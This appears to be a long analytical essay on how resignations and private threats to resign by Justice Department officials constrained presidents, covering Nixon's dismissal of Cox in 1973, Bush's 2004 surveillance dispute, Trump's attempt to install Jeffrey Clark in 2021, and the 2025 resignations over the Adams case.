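Many members of Congress were away for the Veterans Day weekend, so the House did not meet until noon on Tuesday 23 October. Time counted at least 24 resolutions that day for impeachment or an inquiry into it, with more than 100 sponsors. *Deschler's Precedents*, the official compilation of House precedents, lists only 12 of the day's measures. Four would have impeached Nixon and five called for investigations. The other three proposed a censure, a new special prosecutor and a formal request for information. Republicans introduced three of the 12. Margaret Heckler of Massachusetts proposed the special prosecutor, and Paul McCloskey of California submitted the request for information and one of the impeachment resolutions.

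Before that weekend, only Robert Drinan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced an impeachment resolution in that Congress, on 31 July. Members kept introducing new ones after 23 October. The Congressional Record for 6 November alone lists one resolution to impeach Nixon, one to investigate whether to impeach him and one asking him to resign.

Twenty-five of the short speeches that opened Tuesday's session addressed the calls for Nixon's removal, some in support and some against. Fifteen mentioned Cox or the special prosecutor's dismissal. Six named Richardson or Ruckelshaus, and all six also talked about Cox. No speaker treated the resignations as a separate grievance.

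Thomas O'Neill, the Democratic House majority leader, said that resigning had been "the only course available to honorable men" and that the administration already had few such men. Charles Vanik, an Ohio Democrat, cited the loss of Richardson, Ruckelshaus and Cox together as his reason for joining the sponsors of impeachment resolutions.

Only two of the ten Republicans who spoke named Richardson or Ruckelshaus, and they drew opposite conclusions. Lawrence Williams of Pennsylvania called the resignations and the dismissal a "180-degree turn" from Nixon's commitment to an impartial investigation. He pointed out that Nixon had picked both men himself and had repeatedly declared complete confidence in their integrity. Because of this reversal, Williams was willing to take part in a debate on impeachment once Congress had confirmed a new vice president. Chalmers Wylie of Ohio cited Richardson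 in Nixon's defence. Richardson had said at his press conference that morning that Nixon had violated no court order, so Wylie asked what the high crime was supposed to be.

Lawrence Hogan, a Maryland Republican on the Judiciary Committee, told the House that the firing of Cox was "not the real issue". He accepted that a president could dismiss his subordinates but objected to a president defying a court.

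### Nixon gives up the tapes

House Republican leaders privately took much the same view as Hogan. Two White House aides, Bryce Harlow and William Timmons, met them that Tuesday. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House and Nixon's nominee to replace Agnew as vice president, told the aides that most Republican members were disturbed, above all by Nixon's failure to release the tapes. He said they could not "go to the wall" for Nixon if he kept the tapes. At a later meeting, the leaders told the aides that Nixon must appoint a new special prosecutor. Ford announced on the House floor that the leadership supported sending the impeachment resolutions to the Judiciary Committee.

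Nixon needed Republican support to stay in office. Democrats had enough votes in the House to impeach him by themselves, but not the two-thirds of the Senate required to convict him.

Charles Alan Wright was preparing to defend the Stennis plan before John Sirica, the district judge who had ordered Nixon to produce the tapes, when he learned that Nixon had changed his position. Time reported that at two o'clock, in a courtroom where everyone still expected him to defend the plan, Wright announced that Nixon "would comply in all respects". This was less than 66 hours after Ziegler told reporters that Nixon had dismissed Cox.

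The White House thought its concession would weaken the impeachment drive, but the messages kept coming. Goldwater said that his were now running 80 to 1 against Nixon, a worse ratio than before the concession. The Senate Watergate committee had counted 8,000, of which ten favoured Cox's dismissal. Time wrote that discontent had now shifted directly to the firing.

### A second special prosecutor

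Members of both chambers introduced more than 20 measures to restore the special prosecutor's job, several of which would have put it outside Nixon's control. One bill, with 53 cosponsors, would have let Judge Sirica appoint the prosecutor. Edward Kennedy's staff found a precedent for it in a 1951 bill to let judges appoint special counsel to assist grand juries, which Time noted Nixon had sponsored as a senator.

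Ford and Senators Hugh Scott and Edward Gurney, all Republicans who had strongly defended Nixon, warned him that Congress would create an independent prosecutor if he did not appoint one. At his press conference on 26 October, Nixon said that Bork would appoint one, and promised the new prosecutor "independence" and "cooperation". He did not guarantee access to presidential papers or further tapes. Scott said he was glad, but wanted an arrangement that assured the prosecutor's "total independence", according to Time.

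On 1 November the administration announced that Leon Jaworski, a Houston lawyer and former president of the American Bar Association, would replace Cox. He took office on 5 November under a regulation that Gesell described as "virtually identical" to Cox's. It preserved the prosecutor's power to contest claims of executive privilege in court and the rule that only extraordinary improprieties could justify removal. A new clause barred Nixon from dismissing Jaworski or limiting his independence without first consulting eight congressional leaders, four from each chamber, and finding that their consensus supported him.

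This protection mattered more than the tapes Nixon had already surrendered. Jaworski subpoenaed 64 more, and Nixon refused to hand them over. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 against Nixon, relying on the regulation to decide that Jaworski could take the president to court. The recordings included three conversations from 23 June 1972, six days after the break-in arrests. The New Republic recounted that about six minutes of these conversations ruined Nixon because they showed him trying to stop the investigation. He announced his resignation on 8 August.

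Nixon had Cox fired but still faced a special prosecutor. The resignations alone could not have secured a replacement for Cox, since neither Richardson nor Ruckelshaus asked for one in his letter or had any power to appoint one.

### The House inquiry and Gesell's ruling

On 30 October the House Judiciary Committee authorised its chairman, the New Jersey Democrat Peter Rodino, to issue subpoenas. On 15 November the House gave the committee a million dollars for investigations. The resolution did not mention impeachment, though the committee's senior Republican, Edward Hutchinson, later said that every member had understood what the money was for. The House formally authorised the inquiry on 6 February 1974, by 410 votes to 4 according to Watergate.info's *Judiciary Committee Impeachment Hearings*. This was necessary because House rules had never made any committee responsible for impeachments.

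Gesell ruled on Cox's dismissal on 14 November, the day before the House approved the money. He found the dismissal illegal because it violated the regulation, which was still in force when Bork signed the letter. As a fallback, Bork argued that he had validly abolished Cox's job by rescinding the regulation on 23 October, with effect from the 21st. Gesell rejected this too. Because Bork had brought the office back within three weeks under nearly the same rules, Gesell concluded that abolishing it was "simply a ruse" for getting rid of Cox.

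The ruling did not reinstate Cox, who had not joined the lawsuit or asked to return. Gesell also saw no public benefit in interrupting Jaworski's work. The ruling was useful as a warning to the administration, which might try to fire Jaworski too if he pressed too hard.

Gesell could reach the question only because members of Congress were among the plaintiffs. He dismissed the consumer advocate Ralph Nader from the case for lack of standing, or a legal stake in the outcome. He let the three members proceed because a ruling would inform their votes on pending bills and a possible impeachment. He also rejected the idea that judges should appoint and supervise the next prosecutor, and wrote that Congress could legislate if it wanted stronger protection.

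### Why Congress could do something about it

The Senate had confirmed Richardson on the basis of an arrangement for Cox, and Nixon gave it a specific grievance by overriding that arrangement. Bella Abzug, a New York Democrat, cited the broken commitment to the Senate in the first minute of her case for impeachment. O'Neill dwelt on a similar promise Nixon had made to the country on television in April. Members of Congress could act on these broken commitments without a court's permission, even though the commitments had no legal force.

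Congress also had people to question. The Senate Judiciary Committee scheduled public hearings on the dismissal, with Cox as the first witness. Richardson, who no longer worked for Nixon, was also available. Because the dispute was about evidence for criminal trials, Congress could respond with familiar measures, such as a subpoena or a bill to create a special prosecutor.

Because the vice presidency was vacant, removing Nixon would have made the Democratic Speaker of the House president, and Republicans could have called impeachment a seizure of power. Williams and Hogan both insisted on confirming Ford as vice president first. Rodino's Democrats decided to hold the confirmation and impeachment hearings at the same time, partly so that a Republican would become president if Nixon left office.

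### How much of this came from the resignations?

Gallup's before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything that happened that Saturday, and a single case can't show what percentage of that effect came from the resignations. But we can still check which proposed causes were present before opinion shifted, what happened when Nixon removed one of them, and what people at the time said had influenced them.

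Months of televised hearings had already persuaded most Americans that Nixon was implicated. After his former counsel John Dean testified that summer, 71 per cent told Gallup that Nixon had been involved in the break-in or the cover-up, but only 18 per cent wanted him forced out, Time reported. The hearings were probably necessary, since a public that thought Nixon innocent would have seen the dismissal very differently, but they cannot explain a jump between Saturday and Sunday. The resignations also could not have worked mainly by convincing people that Nixon was guilty, because most already thought so. O'Neill had a better explanation. He said people had been patient because a special prosecutor was on the case, and Nixon had now left them no recourse except the House.

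The Democratic majority also does little to explain the timing. Democrats had controlled both chambers throughout Nixon's presidency, and Drinan's July resolution had gone nowhere. According to an essay in American Heritage, leading Democrats found reasons not to act, and only an outrage on this scale forced Congress to even pretend to act. On 23 October several southern Democrats spoke up for Nixon, including Otto Passman of Louisiana, who predicted that Nixon would be remembered as the greatest president the country had ever had. The majority mattered more afterwards, because it meant that a Democratic-controlled committee ran the inquiry.

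There is stronger evidence that the tapes drove the reaction. On Tuesday, Republican leaders mainly wanted the tapes, and support for removing Nixon dropped after he agreed to hand them over, although Gallup attributed the drop partly to other events. But the drop did not last, and telegrams kept arriving. The sealed offices also alarmed people. Senator Robert Byrd, who had earlier urged restraint, compared what had happened to the methods of the Brownshirts and the Gestapo.

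Cox's dismissal is the most likely main cause of the outcry. Most of the members who spoke on Tuesday mentioned it, and it remained the main complaint after Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes. Dismissing a popular figure can also prompt thousands of telegrams without anyone else resigning. O. C. Fisher, a Texas Democrat defending Nixon, reminded the House that this had happened when Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951. Time's Man of the Year article for 1973, reproduced by the Ninth Circuit (2013), also attributed the "fire storm of protest" to Cox's dismissal and described Richardson's resignation as "further arousing" the indignation.

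That ranking seems right, but it leaves out Richardson's press conference on Tuesday. The White House had been telling reporters that Cox alone had wrecked a reasonable compromise. Richardson said he still believed in the administration's general purposes, but that in Cox's position he too would have refused to comply. This would have been easy to dismiss if it had come from Cox's Democratic friends. On Friday Nixon nevertheless repeated that Cox alone had wrecked the compromise, and said Richardson was among those who had approved the Stennis plan. In a transcript that Past Daily reproduces, he also cited Richardson in support of the claim that a president had the constitutional right to dismiss anyone in the government. Richardson's moderation had given both Nixon and Wylie something to use.

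If Richardson had obeyed and dismissed Cox himself, Cox would still have held his press conference, the tapes would still have been in the White House, and most of Tuesday's speakers could have made the same speeches. But Nixon could then have said that the man the Senate had trusted to protect the investigation had reviewed Cox's conduct and decided he had to be dismissed. Williams, the one Republican that day who counted the resignations against Nixon, would have had much less reason to give for changing his mind.

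## Threats to resign that stayed private: 2004 and January 2021

Nixon learned how much his attorney general's resignation would hurt him only after it happened. George W. Bush in March 2004 and Donald Trump in January 2021 each learned that senior Justice Department officials were preparing to resign if he went ahead with his plan, and each changed course before anyone resigned. The public didn't know about either confrontation at the time.

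### A surveillance programme and a missing signature

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bush authorised secret surveillance activities by the National Security Agency (NSA). In one of them, the NSA intercepted communications into and out of the United States when it had reason to think that one party belonged to al-Qaeda. It did so without the special court order that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required. Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days in a single document, and each time the attorney general, John Ashcroft, certified that it was lawful.

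No law required that certification. Alberto Gonzales, who was White House counsel in 2004, told investigators for the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community that it reassured the NSA and the private companies cooperating with the agency, and that it would help politically if Congress or an inspector general ever looked into the programme (*Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program*, 2009).

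For the first year and a half a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, did all the legal work. His successors, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, found serious faults in it. Yoo had argued that the 1978 act did not apply to wartime operations, but left out a section that allowed interception without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declared war. His memoranda also did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing. James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, shared their concerns, and on 4 March 2004 Ashcroft agreed too. Later that day, a week before the current authorisation was due to expire, Ashcroft went into hospital with severe pancreatitis and Comey took over his powers.

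### The hospital visit and the resignation letters

On 9 March Vice President Dick Cheney told Comey that refusing to certify the programme would risk thousands of lives. Comey replied that he could not support certain activities unless the White House modified them. The Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the programme had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

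The next evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, Bush's chief of staff, set out for Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft's wife had banned visitors and calls, but a call from the White House had got through. Comey told the Senate in 2007 that he had "some recollection" that Bush himself had made it. In the transcript in Salon's *The hospital room showdown* (2007), Comey says he told his own chief of staff to get as many of Comey's people as possible to the hospital, then phoned the FBI director, Robert Mueller.

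Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin reached Ashcroft's hospital room first. Gonzales and Card then arrived, Gonzales carrying the new authorisation in an envelope. Ashcroft, whom Mueller described in his notes that evening as "feeble, barely articulate", set out his legal objections and then said they did not matter, because Comey was the attorney general. Gonzales and Card left after five minutes, according to the agents guarding Ashcroft.

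Bush signed the authorisation the next morning despite Comey's refusal, and Gonzales certified it in place of the attorney general, so the programme continued without interruption. The new text asserted that the president's powers as commander in chief overrode any conflicting law.

Comey then drafted a resignation letter, and so did Goldsmith, who listed the "shameful" scene at the hospital among his grievances. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 March, Mueller wrote by hand that he was withdrawing the FBI from the programme. He added that he would have to resign if Bush ordered the bureau to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general. Comey later named five other officials who he believed were ready to resign, and thought much of his staff would have followed him.

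In testimony quoted by KPBS (2007), Comey said that Ashcroft's chief of staff had urged him to delay resigning until Ashcroft "was well enough to resign with me". The Washington Times (2007) reported that Ashcroft had threatened to resign. According to the inspectors general, however, Comey had testified only that the chief of staff thought Ashcroft was likely to resign.

Bush met alone with Comey and then with Mueller on the morning of 12 March. Comey explained the legal problems and came away thinking that Bush's staff had not fully informed him of them. Bush asked for time until 6 May, when the authorisation would next expire. Mueller then told Bush he was considering resigning, and Bush instructed him to work with Comey and the others to resolve the legal concerns.

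On 16 March Comey wrote that the department still could not find a legal basis for certain activities and that those activities should stop immediately. Gonzales replied that evening that Bush had already "addressed definitively" what the law meant. The next day Bush modified some activities and discontinued others that the department considered legally unsupported.

### What Bush gave up and what he kept

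Details of the activities Bush dropped were still classified in 2009. He kept the warrantless interception of international communications. On 6 May Goldsmith and Philbin finished a 108-page memorandum that justified it on new grounds, arguing that Congress had permitted it by authorising military force after the September 11 attacks. The interception later continued under orders from the surveillance court, and Bush let the last of his own authorisations expire in February 2007. A 2008 law gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for this part of the programme.

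So the threat achieved roughly what the officials had asked for, which was much less than a critic of warrantless surveillance would have wanted. ABA Journal's *Former and Future AGs Clashed on Wiretaps* reports that the programme ran for about three weeks before it was changed, while the inspectors general date Bush's decision to six days after he signed. Both could be right if the agencies needed another two weeks to carry out the decision.

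The inspectors general's account of 17 March gives no reason for Bush's decision. He may have found Comey's legal argument convincing once he heard it in person, but Gonzales was still rejecting that argument on Bush's behalf the night before. The FBI's withdrawal is another possible reason, because the bureau followed up the NSA's leads. Bush was also running for re-election that November. He could not have kept the departures of his attorney general, deputy attorney general and FBI director out of the newspapers, and reporters would have wanted to know what they had in common. The Washington Times (2007) noted that Comey's story drew comparisons with the Saturday Night Massacre, and Bush's advisers could have made the same comparison at the time. Concern about publicity before the election seems to me the most plausible explanation, though the sequence of events fits all three.

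### January 2021: a letter for Georgia

There is much better evidence of what changed the president's mind in 2021, because most of the people in the room later described the conversation to Congress.

Trump had lost the November 2020 election and was claiming fraud. His attorney general, William Barr, announced on 1 December that the Justice Department had found no fraud large enough to have changed the result. Barr left before Christmas, and his deputy, Jeffrey Rosen, became acting attorney general. Rosen told the House January 6 select committee's *Hearing on the January 6th Investigation* (2022) that Trump called or met him almost every day from 23 December to 3 January. Trump wanted a special counsel, a lawsuit in the Supreme Court and a public statement. Rosen's deputy, Richard Donoghue, took notes during a call on 27 December in which Trump asked the two men to "just say the election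 was corrupt" and leave the rest to him and Republican congressmen.

Rosen and Donoghue refused, but Jeffrey Clark was willing. Clark ran the department's environmental division and was acting head of its civil division. Neither division had any role in investigating election fraud. On 28 December he sent his superiors a draft letter to Georgia's leaders. It claimed that the department had "identified significant concerns" about the result in several states, and recommended that the Georgia legislature meet in special session to consider approving different electors, the people who formally cast a state's votes for president. Clark had prepared versions for other states too. He left space for his own signature and those of Rosen and Donoghue.

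As with the surveillance programme, the White House wanted the department's name on a document because other people trusted the department. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which investigated the affair in 2021, Clark told Rosen he would turn down Trump's offer of Rosen's job if Rosen helped with the plan. Rosen would not sign. On Sunday 3 January, three days before Congress was due to count the electoral votes, Clark told Rosen that he had accepted the job. By 4:19 that afternoon, the White House call log listed Clark as acting attorney general.

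### The meeting in the Oval Office

Rosen arranged to see Trump at 6:15 and used the two hours before the meeting to find allies. The White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, promised his support. Donoghue and Patrick Hovakimian, Rosen's former chief of staff, called the assistant attorneys general, who run the department's divisions, and asked what they would do if Clark took over. Eric Dreiband of the civil rights division said at once that there was no way he was staying. The others on the call also said they would resign, though Donoghue asked John Demers, who ran the national security division, to stay for the country's sake. Donoghue and Hovakimian could not reach another assistant attorney general, Makan Delrahim.

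Hovakimian also drafted an email announcing that he and Donoghue were resigning. The draft, which the Department of Justice (2021) later gave to investigators, accused Trump of trying to use the department's law enforcement powers "for improper ends". Richardson's resignation letter had not accused Nixon of anything. Hovakimian never sent the email, as ABC 17 News' *Justice official accused Trump of using DOJ to push election fraud claims* reported, but the draft is good evidence that the officials were serious about resigning.

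The meeting lasted about three hours. Trump began by saying that Rosen was not going to do anything, while Clark at least might. "What do I have to lose?" he asked. Donoghue argued that Clark was unqualified, pointing out that he had never tried a criminal case. Trump asked Donoghue what he would do if Clark got the job, and Donoghue said he would resign immediately. Trump turned to Steven Engel, the head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, and said, "Steve, you wouldn't resign, would you?" Engel said he would.

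Donoghue told Trump that two resignations would not matter, but that Trump would lose the department's entire leadership within hours. He said hundreds more people might resign within three days, and asked, "What is that going to say about you?" Donoghue was guessing at the hundreds, because he had asked only the heads of divisions. He said he did not know what the United States attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors around the country, would do.

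Engel made a different argument. He said that nobody would read the letter to Georgia, because people would see only that Trump had gone through two attorneys general in two weeks "until you found the environmental guy to sign this thing". The story would be "the disaster of Jeff Clark", and no one would talk about election fraud. He added that Clark would be left leading a graveyard. Cipollone told the select committee that Engel's response had a noticeable effect on Trump and was a turning point.

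Cipollone and his deputy, Patrick Philbin, had also threatened to resign, according to Talking Points Memo's *Senate Report On Trump's Attempts To Weaponize DOJ To Overturn 2020 Election*. Philbin had been in Ashcroft's hospital room 17 years earlier.

By the last 15 minutes of the meeting, Trump had decided not to appoint Clark, and he did not change his mind when Clark asked him to reconsider. But he did not fire Clark or accept that he had lost the election. About an hour and a half later, he called Donoghue about a truck supposedly full of shredded ballots. He also forced out the US attorney in Atlanta, BJay Pak, for doing too little about Trump's fraud claims, and bypassed the normal line of succession to replace him. On 6 January, he repeated those claims to the crowd near the White House before the attack on the Capitol. The threat to resign kept the department's name off the letter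 but had no visible effect on anything else Trump was doing.

Most of this testimony comes from people who look good in it. Clark invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself when investigators asked him about the letter. But Cipollone's account supports Donoghue's and Engel's on the central point, and the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) also reported that Trump abandoned the plan only after the threats to resign.

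### Why a threat can work before anyone leaves

Trump was responding to the news coverage he expected if the officials resigned. A president who faces a threat to resign has to estimate how likely the officials are to leave, how much damage their departure would do, and how useful the order would still be without them.

Let *q* be the chance that they will really leave and *L* the damage if they do. Let *B* be what the order is worth to the president if they stay after all, and *b* what it is worth once they have gone. Going ahead gains him *B* if they were bluffing, and *b* − *L* if they were not. He does better to give way when

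*q*(*L* − *b*) > (1 − *q*)*B*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the order is worth 10 with the department intact.

| Illustrative case | Damage (*L*) | Worth of the order afterwards (*b*) | President gives way if he thinks the threat is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official, easily replaced | 3 | 9 | Never gives way |
| Mass resignation, order keeps most of its value | 12 | 9 | More than 77% likely to be real |
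| Mass resignation, order becomes worthless | 12 | 0 | More than 45% likely to be real |

In the first row, the president goes ahead even if he is certain that the official will leave. Comey was in this situation on 11 March, when Gonzales could replace his signature overnight. Donoghue conceded that the same was true of himself and Engel. A threat to resign is stronger when many officials make it together, because a president can fill one vacancy quietly but has to explain why a dozen people left on the same evening.

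Engel's argument moves the president from the second row to the third. The letter was useful to Trump only if people in Georgia believed it was the Justice Department's considered view, and they would not have believed that if the department's leaders had just resigned over it. Resignations are especially threatening when an order depends on the credibility of the people asked to carry it out. Bush's programme was less vulnerable in this way, since the NSA could intercept calls whatever anybody thought of the certification, but it did rely on the FBI and private companies being willing to help.

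The officials also have to be able to leave, and the president has to believe that they will. Here a low cost of leaving is an advantage. Rosen pointed out that the administration had only 17 days left, and joked that being replaced by Donoghue would have meant 17 days' vacation. An observer trying to judge the order from a resignation would discount one that cost so little salary. For Trump, deciding whether Donoghue meant it, the small cost made the threat more believable. (A president's ability to predict the refusal is what matters, so an AI system known to refuse certain orders might conceivably deter them too.)

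*L* would have been large only if the public believed the resigners. Trump and Bush had appointed most of them. Engel reminded Trump that he had served through four attorneys general, and Ashcroft had been certifying the surveillance programme since 2001. It would have been hard to dismiss either man as an opponent looking for an excuse to leave.

Unlike the officials of 2021, those of 2004 could not have publicly explained their resignations, so their letters would have had to be vague. Even three years later, when part of the programme was public, Comey told the Senate only of "a particular classified program", in the excerpt in In These Times' *For the record a portion of the transcript of James Comey's testimony*. But Congress could have questioned the officials in closed session, and several unexplained departures at the top of the Justice Department and the FBI might have alarmed people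 more than explained ones.

### What the public did not know

The obvious objection to settling such matters privately is that nobody else knows about them. Americans learned of the warrantless interception in December 2005, 21 months after the hospital visit, when The New York Times reported it. The outline of the dispute emerged some time before Comey testified in May 2007 (Wittes, 2007, *James Comey's Damning Testimony*), but the Los Angeles Times called his the first eyewitness account (*Panel told of a sickbed face-off*). By then voters had re-elected Bush, and the Senate had confirmed Gonzales as attorney general without hearing about his visit to the hospital. Senators wrote to Gonzales about the visit the day after Comey testified (Senate Democratic Caucus, 2007), and several members of Congress again called for him to resign. A fuller version of the inspectors general's findings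 came out only after The New York Times sued for it, according to the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG).

On the afternoon of the hospital visit, Cheney and others in the Bush administration briefed eight congressional leaders on the dispute, but invited nobody from the Justice Department. Gonzales later said the leaders' consensus was to continue the programme. Three of the Democrats present, Nancy Pelosi, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, denied that there was such a consensus. If Comey had been there, the leaders would at least have heard the legal objections from someone who held them.

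The silence in January 2021 was much shorter but came at a worse time. On 22 January, 19 days after the meeting and two days after Trump left office, the New York Times revealed the plan to install Clark, according to *Subverting Justice* (2021), the Senate committee's report. In those 19 days, a mob attacked the Capitol and the House impeached Trump. Marchers on their way to the Capitol stopped outside the Justice Department to chant "Do your job!" at officials who had nearly resigned three days earlier. The marchers could have known that Barr had found no decisive fraud, since he had said so publicly, but not that Trump had tried to replace the department's head with someone who would say the opposite.

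These threats arguably succeeded because they were private. A president can drop a plan that nobody has heard of without admitting defeat. Gonzales told Comey on 16 March that the legal question was closed, and Bush reversed himself the next day without explaining the contradiction to anyone. Trump could tell Clark no and keep him on. If the officials had resigned first, much of the damage would already have been done, and giving way would have saved the president less. They also could no longer have obstructed him. If Rosen and his colleagues had resigned on the afternoon of 3 January, Clark could have sent the letter that night.

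This reply can be overstated. Nixon retreated publicly less than three days after the Saturday Night Massacre, because the damage was still growing. Public pressure also led to the appointment of a new special prosecutor with written protections, whereas the officials in 2004 and 2021 got no safeguard that would bind the next president, or even the sitting one a week later.

Keeping a resignation threat private is easiest to defend while the order is still pending. The officials of 2004 and 2021 had different reasons for staying silent after that. Comey was bound by classification, and a leak would have exposed a programme that he thought partly lawful. Rosen and Donoghue had no such secret to keep on 4 January, but Trump could still appoint Clark, and a public accusation might have provoked him into doing it. That is a serious reason for waiting until 20 January, but a weaker one for letting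 Congress count the votes on 6 January without knowing what the president had just attempted.

Private threats also depend heavily on who holds office. Jurecic, Klehm and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Senate Report Shows How Close American Democracy Came to Disaster* that the good faith of officials is a fragile defence. At the 2022 hearing Adam Kinzinger, a Republican member of the select committee, imagined a president who screened applicants to the Justice Department by asking whether they were loyal to him or to the Constitution. Donoghue could threaten Trump with the loss of the whole leadership because every division head he reached that Sunday was prepared to leave. If Trump had filled those posts with people like Clark, the same call would have produced no threat.

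## Public resignations in 2025 and 2026 and what followed them

Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, also made her threat privately. On 12 February 2025 she wrote to Attorney General Pam Bondi that she could not carry out an order to drop the corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. She asked for a meeting, and offered to resign if Bondi would neither meet her nor reconsider. In 2004 and 2021 the president gave way when officials privately threatened to resign, but this time the Justice Department accepted the resignation the next day and looked for someone else to carry out the order.

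Sassoon objected to a single order addressed to her office. Other officials who left in 2025 and 2026 objected to a policy, such as a war, that would go ahead whether or not they stayed, so they had to rely on persuading people.

### The order to drop the Adams case

In September 2024 a grand jury charged Adams with bribery, wire fraud and soliciting illegal foreign contributions. The case concerned travel benefits and campaign money from Turkish nationals. The trial judge, Dale Ho (2025), gives the fullest account of what happened to the case in *Opinion and Order*.

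On 31 January 2025 Adams's lawyers and the Manhattan prosecutors met Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, who had come from a job as a defence lawyer for Donald Trump. Sassoon wrote that Adams's lawyers repeatedly urged "what amounted to a quid pro quo", in which the mayor could help with immigration enforcement only if the department dropped the indictment. She also wrote that Bove reprimanded one of her team for taking notes and had the notes collected at the end of the meeting. Adams and his lawyers denied offering any trade.

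On 10 February, Bove ordered Sassoon to seek dismissal of the charges against Adams "without prejudice", which would leave the government free to bring them again. He said that the next US attorney would review the case after the mayoral election in November. The department had not assessed the evidence before deciding to seek dismissal. Bove argued that Damian Williams, the former US attorney in Manhattan, had created an appearance of impropriety by his public actions, and that the prosecution was keeping Adams from devoting himself to fighting illegal immigration and violent crime.

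Unlike Richardson's 1973 letter, Sassoon's contained accusations. Over nine pages, she rebutted each of Bove's reasons for dismissing the charges. She wrote that the investigation began before Williams took office, that experienced career prosecutors had recommended or approved the charges, and that their timing followed department policy on elections. She called the mayor's case for dismissal an improper offer of help with immigration. She also warned Bondi that the request was "likely to backfire by inviting skepticism and scrutiny from the court" (reproduced in Mueller, She Wrote, *The Sassoon Letter to Pam Bondi*, 2025).

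Hagan Scotten, the lead prosecutor on the case, resigned soon after her. In *Resignation Letter of Hagan Scotten*, Scotten (2025) pointed out to Bove that nobody had asked him to file the motion. He wrote that some people would see the mistake in light of their generally negative views of the new administration, and added, "I do not share those views." He expected Bove to eventually find someone who was "enough of a fool, or enough of a coward" to file it.

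Bove's reply to Sassoon repeats Nixon's argument to Bork. Bove accused her of claiming a right to interpret the Constitution against the policies of an elected president and a Senate-confirmed attorney general. The president's authority to set priorities is hard to dispute, because voters choose presidents, not prosecutors. But obeying Bove would also have required Sassoon to stand in front of a judge and give reasons she thought were false.

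### Finding someone to sign

Bove moved the case to the Public Integrity Section in Washington, which prosecutes corrupt officials, but at first this did not get the case dropped. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order to Drop Eric Adams Case Spurs String of Resignations* (2025), within hours two officials there had followed Sassoon in resigning, including the section's acting chief, John Keller. By the end of Thursday 13 February, five Washington lawyers had resigned.

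On Friday Bove called the remaining lawyers, roughly two dozen by The Spokesman-Review's count, to a video meeting and gave them an hour to decide among themselves who would file. Crosswell told Bondi in *My Resignation Letter* that Bove wanted two names. People in touch with lawyers at the meeting said Bove made clear that those who refused could lose their jobs and those who signed could be promoted. Edward Sullivan, a senior lawyer in the section, agreed to sign. The Independent, citing Reuters, reported that he did so to take the pressure off his colleagues.

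Sullivan, Bove and a supervisor in the criminal division signed the motion, and the department filed it that evening. Bove was willing to sign it himself, so he presumably wanted a career lawyer's name beside his because of how it would look to the judge or the public. The resignations had delayed him by four days at most.

Seven prosecutors had resigned by then, which Michigan Public (2025) called the department's biggest mass resignation in recent memory. Ryan Crosswell, who had been in Friday's meeting, also left, without another job or health insurance arranged. Three Manhattan prosecutors whom the department had suspended resigned in April. They wrote that the department had demanded they admit wrongdoing before they could return, according to the Revolving Door Project's running list of departures, *The Would-Be Pawns Sacrificing Their Own Civil Service Jobs* (2026).

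### How the letters reached a judge

Presidents can carry out most decisions without asking a court. Dropping federal charges after an indictment is an exception, because Rule 48(a) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires the judge's permission. The prosecutors' objections therefore reached a judge who had to decide whether to allow the dismissal and whom Trump could not fire.

A group of former federal judges submitted a brief to Ho and attached the letters, Bove's memo and press reports of the one-hour deadline. Ho questioned Bove at a hearing on 19 February. Court documents made public in March included the prosecutors' private messages and a franker draft of Sassoon's letter (Associated Press, 2025).

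Ho ruled on 2 April. He found "no evidence—zero" that the prosecutors had improper motives, and called the department's claim of impropriety pretextual. He was also unpersuaded by the argument about immigration, writing that everything about it "smacks of a bargain". Three days after Bove's memo, with the indictment still in force, Adams had announced that he would let immigration officers operate at the Rikers Island jail. On television the next day, Trump's "border czar" said that if the mayor failed to deliver, he would ask, "Where the hell is the agreement we came to?" Executive Functions' *The Dangerous Legacy of the Adams Prosecution* summarises the administration's position as being that it had made no bargain and had only taken the mayor's support into account.

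Ho nevertheless dismissed the case. A court cannot make the Justice Department prosecute anyone, and he knew of no authority for appointing a prosecutor of his own. If he had refused the motion, the speedy-trial rules would have forced him to dismiss the case in 70 days anyway. emptywheel's *Judge Dale Ho Upends Emil Bove’s Weaponization* treats this point as decisive. He dismissed the case with prejudice, so the government can never bring the same charges again or hold them over Adams.

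The department had wanted to end the prosecution but keep the power to revive it. The ruling ended the case permanently. That was a real restraint on the executive, but an odd victory for the people who resigned, because they had wanted to try Adams and were preparing to add an obstruction charge.

It is also unclear how much of the restraint came from the resignations. Bove's memo stated the immigration argument openly, the mayor's lawyers filed their own letter about it, and the border czar had been on television. Adams had asked for dismissal with prejudice, and the department did not oppose the request. Ho might have reached the same result if nobody had quit. But Sassoon gave him an inside account of the January meeting and a detailed answer to the claim about Williams, and he quoted her at length on both. If she had signed the motion, it would have come from the office that brought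 the charges, with no sign that anyone there disagreed.

Congress did far less. Senate Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025), who called Bove's reasoning "nakedly partisan", wrote to the department's inspector general the day after Sassoon left. In March two senior House Democrats, Raskin and Crockett (2025), demanded information from Bondi. In April Democrats held what NBC called a "shadow hearing", at which Crosswell testified. In *Opening Statement of Ryan Crosswell*, he greets two "ranking members" (the senior minority-party members of committees) and no chairman. Without a majority, the Democrats could not compel Bove or Bondi to testify. Trump later nominated Bove to be a judge, as ABA Journal's *Trump judicial nominee Bove denies whistleblower allegations at hearing* reported.

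### Minnesota, January 2026

On 7 January 2026 an immigration officer, Jonathan Ross, shot and killed a motorist, Renee Good, in Minneapolis. Two groups of about six lawyers each then left the Justice Department. The groups are easy to confuse because they are similar in size, and the Revolving Door Project lists both under one heading.

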